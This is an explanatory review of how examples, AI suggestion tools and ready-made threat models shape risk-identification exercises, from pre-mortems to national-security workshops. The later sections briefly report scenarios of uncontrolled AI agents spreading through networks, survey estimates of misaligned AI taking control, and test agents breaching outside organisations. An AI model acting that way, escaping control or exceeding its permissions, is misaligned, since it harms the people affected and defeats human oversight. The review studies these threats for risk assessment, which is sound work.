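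The toy model roughly illustrates how the effect could build up. Suppose the members of a team can all think of the same ten hazards, each with a strength of 1. If they work alone, the strengths stay at 1, and the organiser pools their lists. If they talk, each hazard rises to a strength of 4 for everybody as soon as someone mentions it. The table shows the average number of thoughts, counting repeats, that the team needs to find a given number of different hazards.

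| Different hazards found | Thoughts needed, working alone | Thoughts needed, hearing one another |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 8.5 | 15.8 |
| 8 | 14.3 | 33.2 |

Talking slightly reduces the number of hazards the team finds at first and reduces it much more later, because each new hazard makes the remaining ones harder to think of. The model probably underestimates groups. People working alone can also get stuck on their own first ideas, which the left-hand column doesn't account for, and the model ignores that group members know different things.

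Bettin's team benefited from those differences. Its software developers and specialists in human behaviour had been worrying about separate parts of the system. When they discussed the failures, they noticed that all the librarians they had worked with were already enthusiastic about the tutoring programme, and that other librarians might not be. Bettin and colleagues also point out that a specialist in either field may miss a failure that has both technical and human causes.

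In a digest of Kohn and Smith's work, the British Psychological Society recommends talking together to explore a few categories in depth, and spending time thinking alone to get variety and unusual ideas. Klein's pre-mortem starts with silent writing, which is consistent with the second recommendation. At Savannah River, the silence can last up to 20 minutes, and the facilitator ends it when fewer than a fifth of the team are still writing.

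Keysor and colleagues compared individual and group pre-mortems in a second experiment with 43 students. They found no significant difference in confidence or understanding and took this as a sign that group discussion did no harm. The poster's test statistic for confidence doesn't match its p-value, though the difference would not be significant on either figure. But 43 students are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and one group could be as confident as the other with a much narrower list of possible failures.

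Groups may also find it harder than individuals to abandon a bad approach, because they remember more. *Individual and Group Performance on Insight Problems*, which tested individuals and three-person groups on picture-and-word puzzles, starts from the observation that people often solve a problem after a break because they have forgotten the approach that was blocking them. In a hazard workshop, the list on the wall makes it even harder to forget the first few ideas.

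### Examples inside the exercises

None of these pre-mortem experiments showed an example failure to some participants and not to others. Mitchell's team varied the certainty of the event, and the later researchers varied the method, the imagined outcome or whether people worked in groups. Kohn and Smith ran the closest test because they varied the ideas that people saw, but their students were suggesting ways to improve a university, not predicting failures. The expectation that an opening story will narrow a pre-mortem therefore rests on experiments in which people designed toys, cups and peanut shellers or suggested campus improvements.

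Yet organisers already seed pre-mortems with examples. EFCOG's instructions allow facilitators to show visual examples and case histories of failed projects before the silent writing, to "enhance the process". EFCOG did not compare sessions with and without case histories. A case history could supply the unusual, specific details that people leave out when they imagine typical failures, but it could equally lead the team to list several versions of the same accident.

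Facilitators using EFCOG's instructions also describe the failure in some detail. In their description, the project is late and far over budget, lawsuits have begun, employees have lost their jobs and former colleagues avoid one another in the street. These are consequences rather than causes, so participants can't copy them onto their list of causes. But a team that works backwards from an overrun and a lawsuit may not think of a project that finishes on time and within budget but has a slow leak that nobody detects for ten years.

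The MITRE (2019) template asks the team to imagine a complete failure and write its own description, in vivid detail and extreme language, before listing any causes. This shared story may limit the causes they look for, as a story from the facilitator would. The template also asks who would be sad about the failure, which could remind the team of affected people who are not in the room.

For the causes, MITRE suggests considering action, inaction, assumptions, priorities, distractions, people, organizations and processes. These are headings, like the domains that Glenn added to his Futures Wheel, and don't give people a specific failure to copy. They lean towards human and organisational causes, and none explicitly covers technology or natural events. That might counteract the tendency Gandhi and colleagues observed to blame luck and the weather. It might also lead a hospital team to spend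 its session on staff priorities and never ask what would happen to its software if a river flooded the server room.

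## What happens when people assessing an AI system are shown example harms?

Researchers who study ordinary AI products, such as chatbots and toys, have come closer to the test that the pre-mortem experiments lacked. They have built tools that show people example harms, some written by a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) and some drawn from news reports. In two studies, they also compared the harms listed by people who had such help with those listed by people who did not.

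People with a tool usually list more harms, but it is harder to tell whether they also cover more kinds of harm, or whether groups that consult similar models produce similar lists.

### Suggestions for people who build with AI

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for people who build applications by writing prompts for a language model. While the user writes a prompt, a symbol warns of possible risks. Clicking it opens a sidebar with news articles about related incidents, along with possible uses and harms written by a language model. The user can also open a diagram that branches from the product's uses to the people affected to the harms, and can edit or add entries. For a translation app, one branch might run from translating a doctor's instructions to a patient's daughter, who reads a mistranslated dose and gives her father too much.

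Before finishing the design, the researchers interviewed ten Google employees who wrote prompts. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI normally considered harms when writing prompts, but none of the six without it did. An example can hardly narrow people's lists of harms if they would otherwise list none.

The researchers then tested Farsight with 42 people. After using it, participants were better at identifying a prompt's potential harms on their own, and they found it more useful than existing resources. According to Wang and colleagues, it also encouraged participants to think about the product's users instead of the model. Participants considered people who are affected without using the product, and harms that lead to further harms.

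People improved at what they could do on their own, so they had learned something and were not just copying from the screen. They may have learned a way of searching, since the diagram takes them from uses to people to harms, much as Glenn's domains take a group around the Futures Wheel. But Farsight also fills in the answers, and someone who has just read a dozen generated harms may look for the same sorts of harm in the next product. They might not notice they are doing this, just as the students who saw hostile creatures passed on the theme without noticing it.

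Both kinds of learning would produce a longer list. To tell them apart, researchers would have to check which harms people stopped mentioning after using the tool. The shift of attention from the model to its users helps someone who had never thought about users. It could also lead an engineer to spend less time on faults in the model, which belong on the list too.

People can also produce narrow lists without a tool. Wang and colleagues cite reviews of the impact statements that NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, began requiring from authors. The statements converged on topics such as privacy and bias and often lacked concrete details.

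### Simulated participants against real ones

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, had language models carry out a whole exercise and compared the results with people's lists. They chose four products: chatbot companions, which are already in wide use; a soft toy that answers children's science questions, which is close to the market; a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, which is at an earlier stage; and an app that matches service providers with people who want to end their lives, which is only a concept.

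The researchers set up six simulated participants, or "agents". Each was a copy of GPT-4.1 mini with a different attitude to AI: alarmed, sceptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. The agents worked through a Futures Wheel without seeing one another's answers. Its third round covered systemic consequences, meaning effects large enough to reach international markets, public health or society as a whole. Each agent sorted the consequences it had listed into risks and benefits, and another model removed duplicates.

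The researchers ran this 30 times for each product. An average run produced 86 consequences for the toy and 110 for the griefbot. Removing benefits and duplicates left an average of 27 distinct risks for the toy and 47 for the griefbot.

For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople did the exercise individually online. The experts assessed products that matched their backgrounds, so teachers assessed the toy and psychologists the griefbot. In each group, 24 people worked unaided, six per product. The other 18 could ask an AI for help through a chat window, or press a button that wrote consequences for them. They covered every product except the chatbot companion. The table gives the number of distinct risks that six people produced for one product.

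| | No AI | AI on request |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7–17 | 23–32 |
| Laypeople | 14–20 | 13–23 |

The experts listed far more risks when they could ask an AI for help, but the number laypeople listed hardly changed. Because the AI button could write entries for them, the model may have written some of the experts' additional risks.

Separate panels then rated the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The 170 experts who rated the agents' risks judged 93% of them systemic. The 120 who rated the people's risks judged 12% to 43% systemic for most groups without AI help, and 43% to 63% with it. People's risks were also concentrated in fewer areas. For the griefbot, 89% were social, and people listed no political or economic risks for any product. The raters did consider people's risks more likely and more severe than the agents', though less novel.

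Seven specialists in relevant fields also reviewed 85 of the risks the agents had listed, excluding those for the chatbot companion. They called the lists broad, and several said that having a list saved them from starting from scratch. They judged about 75% of the risks systemic and set others aside as vague, not really caused by the product, or true of any AI; one remarked that data breaches "happen all the time".

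The specialists also added 19 risks of their own. For example, a child might tell the toy about abuse at home, and the information might never reach the school or the police. Mass adoption of the toys could add to electronic waste, and the app could open a grey market in drugs. The agents had missed at least 19 of the 104 risks on the combined list, or 18%. Reading 85 examples didn't stop the specialists from thinking of others, but without a similar group that saw no examples, we can't tell whether they would have thought of more on their own.

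### Does the comparison favour the agents?

Fröhling and colleagues conclude that agents are better for breadth and people for judgement. The first conclusion follows partly from the study's design. In the third round, the agents' instructions defined a systemic consequence and told them to list several, each ending in a significant impact stated as a certainty. The raters also had a definition when they judged whether each risk was systemic, so the agents had written to the raters' standard. The people used an interface with the same three rounds. Unless its last prompt gave them the same definition, a participating teacher asked for third-order consequences had no particular reason to think about international markets.

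The percentages for people are also unstable. Experts without AI help listed only 7 to 17 risks per product, so reclassifying one risk would change the share by 6 to 14 percentage points. Their share was 12% for the griefbot and 100% for the assisted dying app. Fröhling and colleagues also give two different figures for the lowest share with AI help, 24% in the introduction and 43% in the results. Different panels rated the two sets, so some of the gap could come from the raters. Only the seven specialists rated both sets.

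The choice of products may also have helped the agents. The researchers dropped two candidates, including AI-powered exoskeletons for workers, because they seemed unlikely to have broad systemic effects. Agents that are good at foreseeing large social consequences might do worse on a product whose main danger is physical injury.

The agents' lists are also less varied than their length suggests. The model that removed duplicates looked only for entries with exactly the same meaning, and in one run it cut 27 risks to 25. Seven of the 31 entries on the published griefbot list are about mental health services: overwhelmed services, demand for new therapies, higher costs, expansion, reduced effectiveness, services filled with people dependent on AI, and disruption. Shah and colleagues would give most of these little credit for variety. Strained health services and weakened social cohesion appear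 on all four products' lists, which suggests the agents would name them for almost any product.

The categories of risk show a similar pattern. Social risks made up 78% of the agents' list for the toy and 86% of people's lists for the chatbot companion. The agents listed few technical risks and no environmental ones, but they did include political and economic risks, which people left out. This is better evidence of breadth than the share of systemic risks.

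### Teams that can ask for help

People in the Fröhling study worked alone, but workplace assessments often involve a team. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, tested an AI tool with teams of four to seven people in the same room. They first held five design workshops with 28 participants. An early version of the tool posted an idea on the team's shared board every five to seven minutes. Participants found these interruptions intrusive, and one called them "patronising". The final version helped only when asked. It could give a hint, write a risk, benefit or mitigation (a way to reduce a risk), sort the entries into groups, or look up past incidents.

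The researchers evaluated this version in ten workshops with 54 new participants. Six teams assessed a chatbot companion, using a Futures Wheel, empathy mapping (which works through what one affected person sees, hears and feels) or free brainstorming. For each method, one team used the tool and another did not. Four more teams assessed software that monitors kidney patients and allocates transplants, using only the Futures Wheel and empathy mapping. Five experts rated each entry from 1 to 5 for plausibility and severity, and from 1 to 3 for novelty and uniqueness, meaning how specific the risk is to the product.

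| | Chatbot, AI | Chatbot, no AI | Kidney, AI | Kidney, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Benefits listed | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Mitigations listed | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Plausibility of risks | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Severity of risks | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Uniqueness of risks | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
| Novelty of risks | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

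For the chatbot, teams with AI listed 48% more entries in total, and raters found their risks more plausible and more severe, but no more unique or novel. For the kidney software, the only significant gains were in the uniqueness of the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations. Govers and colleagues report 22% more entries for the kidney software, but that figure matches only the increase in benefits. The counts in their table add up to 138 entries with AI and 98 without, a rise of 41%.

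Most of the extra entries were benefits and mitigations. Teams with AI listed only 20% more risks for the chatbot and 10% more for the kidney software. Fewer than a quarter of all ideas came directly from the AI. If a quarter of the chatbot risks did, the teams with AI came up with 72 of their 96 risks themselves, compared with 80 for the teams without AI. The tool may have replaced a few of the risks people would have listed, although the difference is well within the normal variation between teams.

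That variation limits all the results. Each combination of method, product and AI condition had only one team, so nobody can separate the effect of the tool from the effect of a talkative or well-informed team. The many ratings make the differences look more certain than they are, because entries from the same team tend to resemble each other.

Govers and colleagues explain the weaker kidney results by arguing that AI amplifies the expertise a team already has. Most people can judge a suggestion about a chatbot and build on it, but probably few of the participants knew much about transplants. Their teams consisted of private-sector workers, researchers and students, with at least two people from computer science on each. The model may also have lacked enough information about the subject, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations. Repeating it with transplant nurses, or with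 a newer model than GPT-4.1, which the researchers used in mid-2025, would help.

Among the teams assessing the chatbot, those with AI finished less anxious and more confident about carrying out a risk assessment. They were also more comfortable recommending the chatbot to a friend, averaging 2.74 out of 5, compared with 1.97 for teams without AI. People usually lose confidence in a plan during a pre-mortem. Here the teams that listed the most risks were more reassured, perhaps because they also listed more than twice as many benefits and found more remedies. Their reassurance is reasonable if the remedies are good, but a team that has only read about a remedy on a sticky note may feel safer than it should.

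### Hints instead of solutions

Govers and colleagues concluded from the workshops that early on AI should give hints instead of complete ideas, and only when a team is stuck or has gone quiet. Its role can grow later, when the team is grouping entries, checking facts or running out of time. Participants mostly used the tool this way. One said nobody in the team wanted to use it until they had come up with their own ideas. Another noticed that people using it under time pressure became "less critical of what the tool said".

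The advice fits the experiments on fixation, because a hint of a few words has fewer features to copy than a finished example. But it rests mainly on what participants wanted and how they behaved. The researchers didn't compare teams that received hints with teams that received complete risks at the same stage, so they can't say how much narrowing the hints prevented.

A hint can also narrow a search. The researchers told the model to read the team's board and point to a gap in three to five words, and gave it ten topics as examples, including privacy breaches, malicious hackers, algorithmic bias and environmental impacts. When the tool wrote a complete risk, it had to pick one of six categories from an existing list of language model risks. These lists should help a team that has overlooked environmental impacts, but a danger outside both lists, such as a nurse entering one patient's results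 under another's name, is less likely to come up.

These instructions probably also explain why the two studies disagree about people. Fröhling and colleagues found that the risks people named were less systemic than those the agents named. Govers and colleagues found that people named more systemic and longer-term risks, while the AI mostly named problems with what the model could or couldn't do. Both teams used models from the GPT-4.1 family, and in each study the output matched the instructions. Fröhling's team told its model to describe effects on society as a whole, while Govers's team told its model to write a specific, actionable risk in under ten words. An organiser who relies on such a tool is therefore also relying on whoever wrote its instructions, usually without having read them.

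Asking for more distant consequences also produces less plausible risks. In the Govers workshops on the kidney software, raters gave risks in the first ring of the Futures Wheel an average plausibility of 3.79, compared with 2.72 for those in the third ring. Only six risks were in the third ring, but plausibility also dropped in the chatbot results, though by less.

### Past incidents as examples

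Both Farsight and the Govers tool can show real cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Participants in the Govers workshops said the cases made the risks more concrete. For the chatbot companion, they read about romance frauds involving relationship chatbots.

Like the case histories in EFCOG's instructions, real incidents can supply details that people leave out when they imagine a typical failure. They can also settle arguments about whether a harm is plausible enough to list.

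The way the tools choose incidents may limit this benefit. Farsight picks articles that resemble the user's prompt, and the Govers tool searches for cases related to the risks the team has already written. A hospital team that writes "cyberattack" will probably receive reports of cyberattacks, which lead it further into an area it had already thought of. Sio and colleagues also found that common examples brought smaller gains in novelty than uncommon ones. Searching for incidents unlike anything the team has written would make better use of the same database.

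Any such collection also includes only harms that have happened and been reported. A new kind of product has few close precedents, so the tool may return cases about older products that fail in other ways.

None of these studies isolated the effect of incidents, because the Govers teams had them along with everything else in the tool. In the Farsight interviews, the ten employees rated related incidents 3.3 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, below model-written harms (3.8) and model-written uses (4.1). These ratings show what people liked, but they may not reflect how the incidents affected them, since Linsey's engineers were poor judges of how an example had affected their own work.

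### When many groups ask the same model

A tool could improve every team's list of possible harms and still leave an industry with a narrower picture of what can go wrong. If many teams consult the same model, each may get suggestions that the team finds new and useful, without knowing that the others got them too.

Suppose that 40 hazards are waiting to be found and that four teams each list 12 of them at random. Some hazards will appear on several lists, and the average number of different hazards across the four lists is 40 × (1 − 0.7⁴), or about 30. Now suppose that a model gives every team the same *s* hazards, and that each team finds the rest of its *n* hazards at random among those remaining. The average total becomes

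*s* + (40 − *s*) × (1 − ((40 − *n*) / (40 − *s*))⁴).

| Hazards on each team's list | Same hazards from the model | Different hazards across four teams |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 30.4 |
| 12 | 3 | 27.9 |
| 12 | 6 | 24.4 |
| 15 | 6 | 30.1 |

In the last row, each team's list is 25% longer than it would be without the model, but the four teams together find no more hazards. A researcher who compared individual teams would report an improvement. The Govers study made that kind of comparison, and it argues that more entries with the same average uniqueness indicate diverse ideas. But a rater who scores one entry at a time can't see that another team has written the same thing.

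Studies of other creative tasks have found this pattern. *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports that result from a comparison of stories people wrote with and without help from a language model. *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reports a similar loss. Both papers studied ideas that people want, such as stories, and used earlier models than those now available. The meta-analysis of essays and artworks mentioned earlier found only a small fall in diversity.

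The 30 repeated runs by Fröhling and colleagues are the closest evidence of what would happen with hazards. Each run resembles a separate team asking the same model about the same product. The mix of risks across six broad categories, including political, economic and social, was almost identical from run to run, with an average similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the same mix. Such broad categories can hide a lot of variety, and the number of different risks did grow as the researchers combined more runs, but it began to level off after about 20 runs.

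Using a different model might not help much. The researchers also tried GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 3.3, and GPT-5 produced about 50% more consequences per run than GPT-4.1 mini. But all three models named mostly social consequences and almost no environmental ones, and all three predicted the decline of mourning traditions for the griefbot. Giving the agents different attitudes increased diversity, but it also changed the balance of the results, because optimistic agents listed more benefits and pessimistic ones more risks. Fröhling and colleagues suggest also assigning different occupations and life experiences, which they did not test.

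They also warn that language models tend to reproduce majority views and familiar stories, so the risks the models generate are mostly rearrangements of ones people have already anticipated. If so, the risks a model adds to a team's list are the ones competitors are most likely to have listed too. The model can still help a team that would have missed a familiar risk.

An organiser could go further and have a model write an entire pre-mortem, as the agents carried out an entire Futures Wheel. This would be quick and would probably produce a longer list than the team's own. But the agents worked from a short description of each product, and a model with only a project plan could not know that the field laptops are slow or that the night staff have had no training. Klein designed the pre-mortem partly to get people to reveal such things. A team that reads a finished list might still add them,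 as the seven specialists did, provided somebody asks for additions and the list doesn't look complete.

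## Do exercises on AI risk mainly repeat the threat models already in circulation?

Governments and think tanks also run exercises on much larger dangers than chatbot companions or talking toys, such as AI-assisted attacks, wars over AI and systems that nobody can control. The organisers usually begin with a threat model, an account of who or what could cause harm, how, and with what result. Judging by exercises that published both their starting material and their results, participants mostly repeat the threat models they were given. Fixation could explain this, but so could the evidence, the choice of participants, or the fact that many organisers never asked for new threats.

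### The threat models in circulation

Some threat models circulate as short lists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) includes a briefing paper by Yong-Bee Lim on how people talk about the subject. Lim mentions that some experts divide AI risks into malicious use, an AI race, failures within organisations and rogue AIs. He also cites an analysis of government and public debate that found four prominent ways of describing AI: an arms race, killer robots, a world without work and an economic gold rush. Lim says nobody can attend a meeting about AI without hearing at least one mention of SkyNet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

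AI companies reinforce some threat models by testing for them. In another Federation of American Scientists briefing paper, Oliver Stephenson notes that Anthropic added precautions for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 because the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had improved. Workshop organisers can quote the results of such tests in their briefing papers, but they have little to include about dangers that nobody tests for.

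Other threat models circulate as stories. *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, is probably the best known recent one. In it, a company uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and competition with China discourages caution.

Campaigners have brought a similar story, in which people lose control of AI, into politics. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI as an existential risk, meaning one that threatens humanity's survival or its long-term future. They found bold claims with little support and few discussions of infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. They also describe how the story spread beyond the journals. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems, and the Center for AI Safety published a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and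 nuclear war. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's warning to the European Parliament. The Center also helped draft a Californian bill on catastrophic harms, which the governor vetoed.

Bareis and colleagues searched for phrases such as "existential risk" and "rogue AI", so they were bound to find papers about loss of control. Their review can't show how much of the wider literature on AI risk is about loss of control, and they argue openly for paying more attention to how societies already use AI. Still, the papers they found contain little about politics or infrastructure, so an organiser who takes scenarios from them will probably start with the same gaps.

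MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses a much wider list of 24 categories from the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue compiled from published classifications. The categories include discrimination, loss of privacy, fraud, false information and job losses as well as weapons and cyberattacks. An organiser can therefore choose a broad or a narrow set of familiar threats, and exercises on national security usually use a narrow one.

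### How a threat model becomes a seed

Existing threat models enter an exercise most directly through a briefing paper. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a workshop that a Canadian think tank held in Ottawa in March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part. Beforehand, the organisers sent them a background paper with ready-made scenarios for 2030.

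Organisers also learn from one another. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list *AI 2027* and the five scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) as examples of scenario studies. Özcan's employer, the Centre for Future Generations, sought informal feedback from the *AI 2027* team and other scenario projects while developing its own scenarios. Sentient Futures, a group concerned with AI and animals, ran the *AI 2027* tabletop exercise once without changes, then rewrote it with an animal welfare scenario.

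A group that cites another project or asks for its advice isn't necessarily copying it. But if three such groups warn of the same danger, their agreement may be little stronger as evidence than agreement among team members who have all read the same incident report.

Funders influence which subjects get exercises. The Future of Life Institute funded and helped organise the Washington roundtable that produced the Federation of American Scientists report, and supplied the author of one of the three briefing papers. RAND, an American research organisation, runs exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI able to do any intellectual task as well as a person. Its donors for this work include several philanthropists and foundations concerned with catastrophic risks. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, and there is no reason to doubt this,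 but money for a centre on AGI makes exercises about AGI more likely.

The choice of participants can narrow a session even if nobody receives a briefing, because instructions to think broadly can't bring out what nobody in the room knows. Suppose that 2% of the professionals an organiser might invite know about a particular weakness, perhaps because they maintain the equipment. If the organiser picks 30 of them at random, the chance that at least one knows about it is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. If the organiser instead picks 30 AI and security specialists, and only 0.2% of such specialists know about it, the chance falls to about 6%.

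### What went in and what came out

The background paper for the Ottawa workshop had three variables: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers lead the field. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe five possible rates of progress and, as examples, three possible situations among developers (many, several close competitors or one leader). If control is simply either reliable or unreliable, there are 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations. The organisers chose five scenarios because they could illustrate a range of largely neglected risks:

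- AI progress stalls, leaving ordinary misuse as the main danger.
- AI improves and spreads so widely that society becomes vulnerable to its failures.
- Several rivals control superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people.
- A single actor controls it.
- Nobody controls it.

The "overarching finding" was that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within about five years. Three of the five scenarios already included superintelligence by 2030, so the finding is close to the premise. The summary also lists six recommendations raised by participants, in the same order as the scenarios. Two of them, on misuse and on the adoption of reliable AI, relate to the first scenario. The others are limits on where society adopts AI, arms-control agreements, checks on any group that controls the technology, and a ban on developing superintelligence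 until a legitimate process judges the risk tolerable.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota call their five scenarios a starting point, and they did not set out to test whether participants could think of other threats. Discussing supplied scenarios naturally produces advice about those scenarios. Participants may have contributed some details, such as the suggestion that AI might need limits in personal companionship, as in nuclear missile launch. But the executive summary draws on both the discussion and the background literature, so a reader can't tell which ideas came from participants.

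The Washington roundtable allows a closer comparison because the Federation of American Scientists published the three briefing papers with the findings. The more than 50 experts who attended broadly agreed that AI could make dangerous biological knowledge available to more people and increase what skilled people can do. They thought testing lagged behind the technology, and they favoured several layers of defence, including checks by companies that make DNA to order. They also complained that too many agencies shared responsibility. All of these points appear in some form in the briefing papers.

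Participants did add a few observations. One pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used AI models from 2022. Several wanted two channels for test results, one public and one protected. These points are useful for measuring a known risk, but the findings contain no new threat.

The findings also omit some of what the briefing papers covered. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute had discussed laboratory accidents, but the three main findings are almost entirely about misuse. Lim had suggested that loss of control over AI needed further exploration, and the findings don't take this up either. Participants may still have discussed both subjects at length. Lim and Stephenson wrote briefing papers and contributed to the final report, so some of the similarity between the papers and the report could come from their shared writers.

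RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a 2025 Paris workshop that RAND held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. About 25 experts gave their views in questionnaires before meeting for sessions on risk thresholds, research into reducing "anticipated risks", and collaboration. They proposed eight actions, including international standards and better tools for measuring risk.

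The Paris participants wanted to move from broad hypothetical scenarios to specific indicators, with responses agreed in advance for when an indicator reaches a set level. This might keep a vivid story from narrowing their thinking, but it could also fix their attention on known dangers, because nobody can choose an indicator for a threat they haven't thought of. Perhaps for this reason, the eight actions still included scenario planning.

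A RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency went furthest in specifying the threat beforehand. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs, each with a different group of 10 to 16 people who played senior officials advising the US president. In the first of two turns, they faced a huge cyberattack that the government was struggling to attribute to anyone. In the second, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents (AI systems that act on their own) had caused it and were spreading through the world's computer networks.

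The players concluded that the government needed to identify attackers quickly, strengthen critical infrastructure and prepare a detailed response plan. The emphasis on identifying attackers came in large part from the script, which hid the attacker for a whole turn. Players also wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI. That finding is more informative, because the organisers could not have got it from the scenario alone.

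RAND's Smith and colleagues designed the exercise to find out what officials would need in a crisis, so repeating the supplied threat was not a failure. In 2026, AI agents under test breached outside organisations. Many published lists named rogue AI and cyberattacks, but none of these exercises began with a failure during testing, so whether the lists foresaw the incidents depends on how much detail one expects.

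| Exercise | Seed | Participants | What came back | Anything new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa workshop | Five scenarios in a background paper | About 30 | Six recommendations that follow the scenarios in order | Possibly some details, such as limits on AI companions |
| Washington roundtable | Three briefing papers | More than 50 | Wider access to dangerous knowledge, slow testing, layered defences | Observations about testing, but no new threat |
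| Paris workshop | Three set themes, after a questionnaire | About 25 | Eight actions for managing risk | A preference for indicators over broad scenarios |
| Robot Insurgency | One scripted attack by rogue AI agents | 10–16 in each of four runs | A need for attribution, resilience and a response plan | Incompatible responses to different suspected attackers |

A game's rules can seed players' ideas just as a briefing paper can. In Intelligence Rising, which academics have been developing since 2019, players represent governments and AI companies in conditions that resemble a race to advanced AI. The designers want to explore plausible futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risks. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the project "validates growing alarm" that runaway competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe technology.

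That conclusion is too strong to draw from a game that begins with competition. If players could cooperate and most groups raced anyway, the results would show something about how people behave under those rules, but not that the rules resemble the real world. Someone who already believed in the race would learn little from seeing it happen in a game, though a player who had never considered it might learn a lot.

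### Rating a ready-made list

Surveys reach more people than workshops, but they can fix the possible answers. In the MIT study, 272 experts rated the 24 categories of risk from the AI Risk Repository. They included academics, government officials, staff of national AI safety institutes and risk managers from large companies. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements separately and then usually see a summary of the group's answers before revising their own.

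The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if nobody took additional measures against it. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. On average, they put the chance at 10% or higher for 18 of the 24 risks. The five with the most severe expected harms were dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

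The ranking covers a fixed list, so it can't show what the list leaves out. The Delphi method may also have brought answers closer together, because participants who see the group's view can move towards it.

The probabilities should be read with some caution, since splitting a danger into separate entries can raise its total estimated probability. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks overlap, so the implied chance could be much lower. Weapons and cyberattacks, for example, often depend on dangerous capabilities, which have their own entry. It would be useful to ask the same experts for a single estimate of the chance of any AI catastrophe before 2030 and see whether it is close to 85%.

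The study gives some evidence that the field is not fixated on one or two threat models. Its experts ranked concentration of power and false information among the worst dangers. Even assuming that governments and companies would take cost-effective measures, they gave five risks, including environmental harm and inequality, more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Neither environmental harm nor inequality is among the six main risks from the Ottawa workshop. The panel with the longer list was concerned about more kinds of danger, but it was also made up of different people, so the list may not explain the difference.

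A smaller survey in 2021 went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and divided the probability among five prominent scenarios and a sixth option for anything else.

The median probability for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, but respondents disagreed sharply. About 77% gave at least one scenario a probability of 5% or less, yet for every scenario at least one respondent gave 70% or more. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The three scenarios in which misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) takes control had a median combined share of 50%. Takeover was therefore the leading concern among these researchers, but they left considerable room for other possibilities.

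"Other scenarios" had the highest median of the six, at 20%. People usually assign too little probability to such a category, as the students with the shortened fault trees did, so this is an unusually strong sign that respondents thought the list was incomplete. Most of the other scenarios that respondents described had no public write-up. So at least some specialists have threat models that are not in circulation, and a workshop that supplies only published scenarios may miss them.

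Some of the scenarios in the survey could happen together, which makes it hard to divide a single total among them. The survey's definition of catastrophe included cases where humanity failed to use AI that could have saved it, which respondents may not have realised. The 60 people who didn't reply may hold different views. The answers predate the release of ChatGPT, so they don't measure what researchers believe now.

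### Four explanations for the repetition

If exercises keep producing the same threats, fixation is one possible cause. A briefing about an AI arms race could make a slow institutional failure harder to think of. The design experiments give good reason to expect this. But none of the four exercises in the table had a comparison group without a briefing, so their results can't show that it happened.

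Participants may instead agree because the evidence points to the same dangers. In that case, a familiar list is a sign of good judgement, just as most lists of fire hazards should mention electrical faults. The Washington roundtable gives this only partial support. Its briefing papers cited early 2024 studies that found AI gave people at most a little help towards biological attacks, and its final report describes many of the most consequential routes as speculative. But Anthropic's precautions a month before the meeting were a reason to think the danger was growing. People can also reasonably focus on an uncertain danger because it would be so severe.

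The choice of participants could produce the same result even if the briefing had no effect. Experts in AI and biology will probably talk about AI and biology, and people who accept an invitation to discuss superintelligence are more likely than most to take it seriously. People in the same field can still disagree sharply, as the respondents to the 2021 survey did, but a group drawn from one field may include nobody who knows how a hospital or a power station works.

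Finally, the organisers may want a rehearsal, which, like a fire drill, isn't expected to reveal new threats. This is the best-supported explanation for Robot Insurgency and a large part of the explanation for the Ottawa and Paris workshops. Rehearsing a known threat becomes a problem only if someone later presents the result as an independent finding that this threat is the important one.

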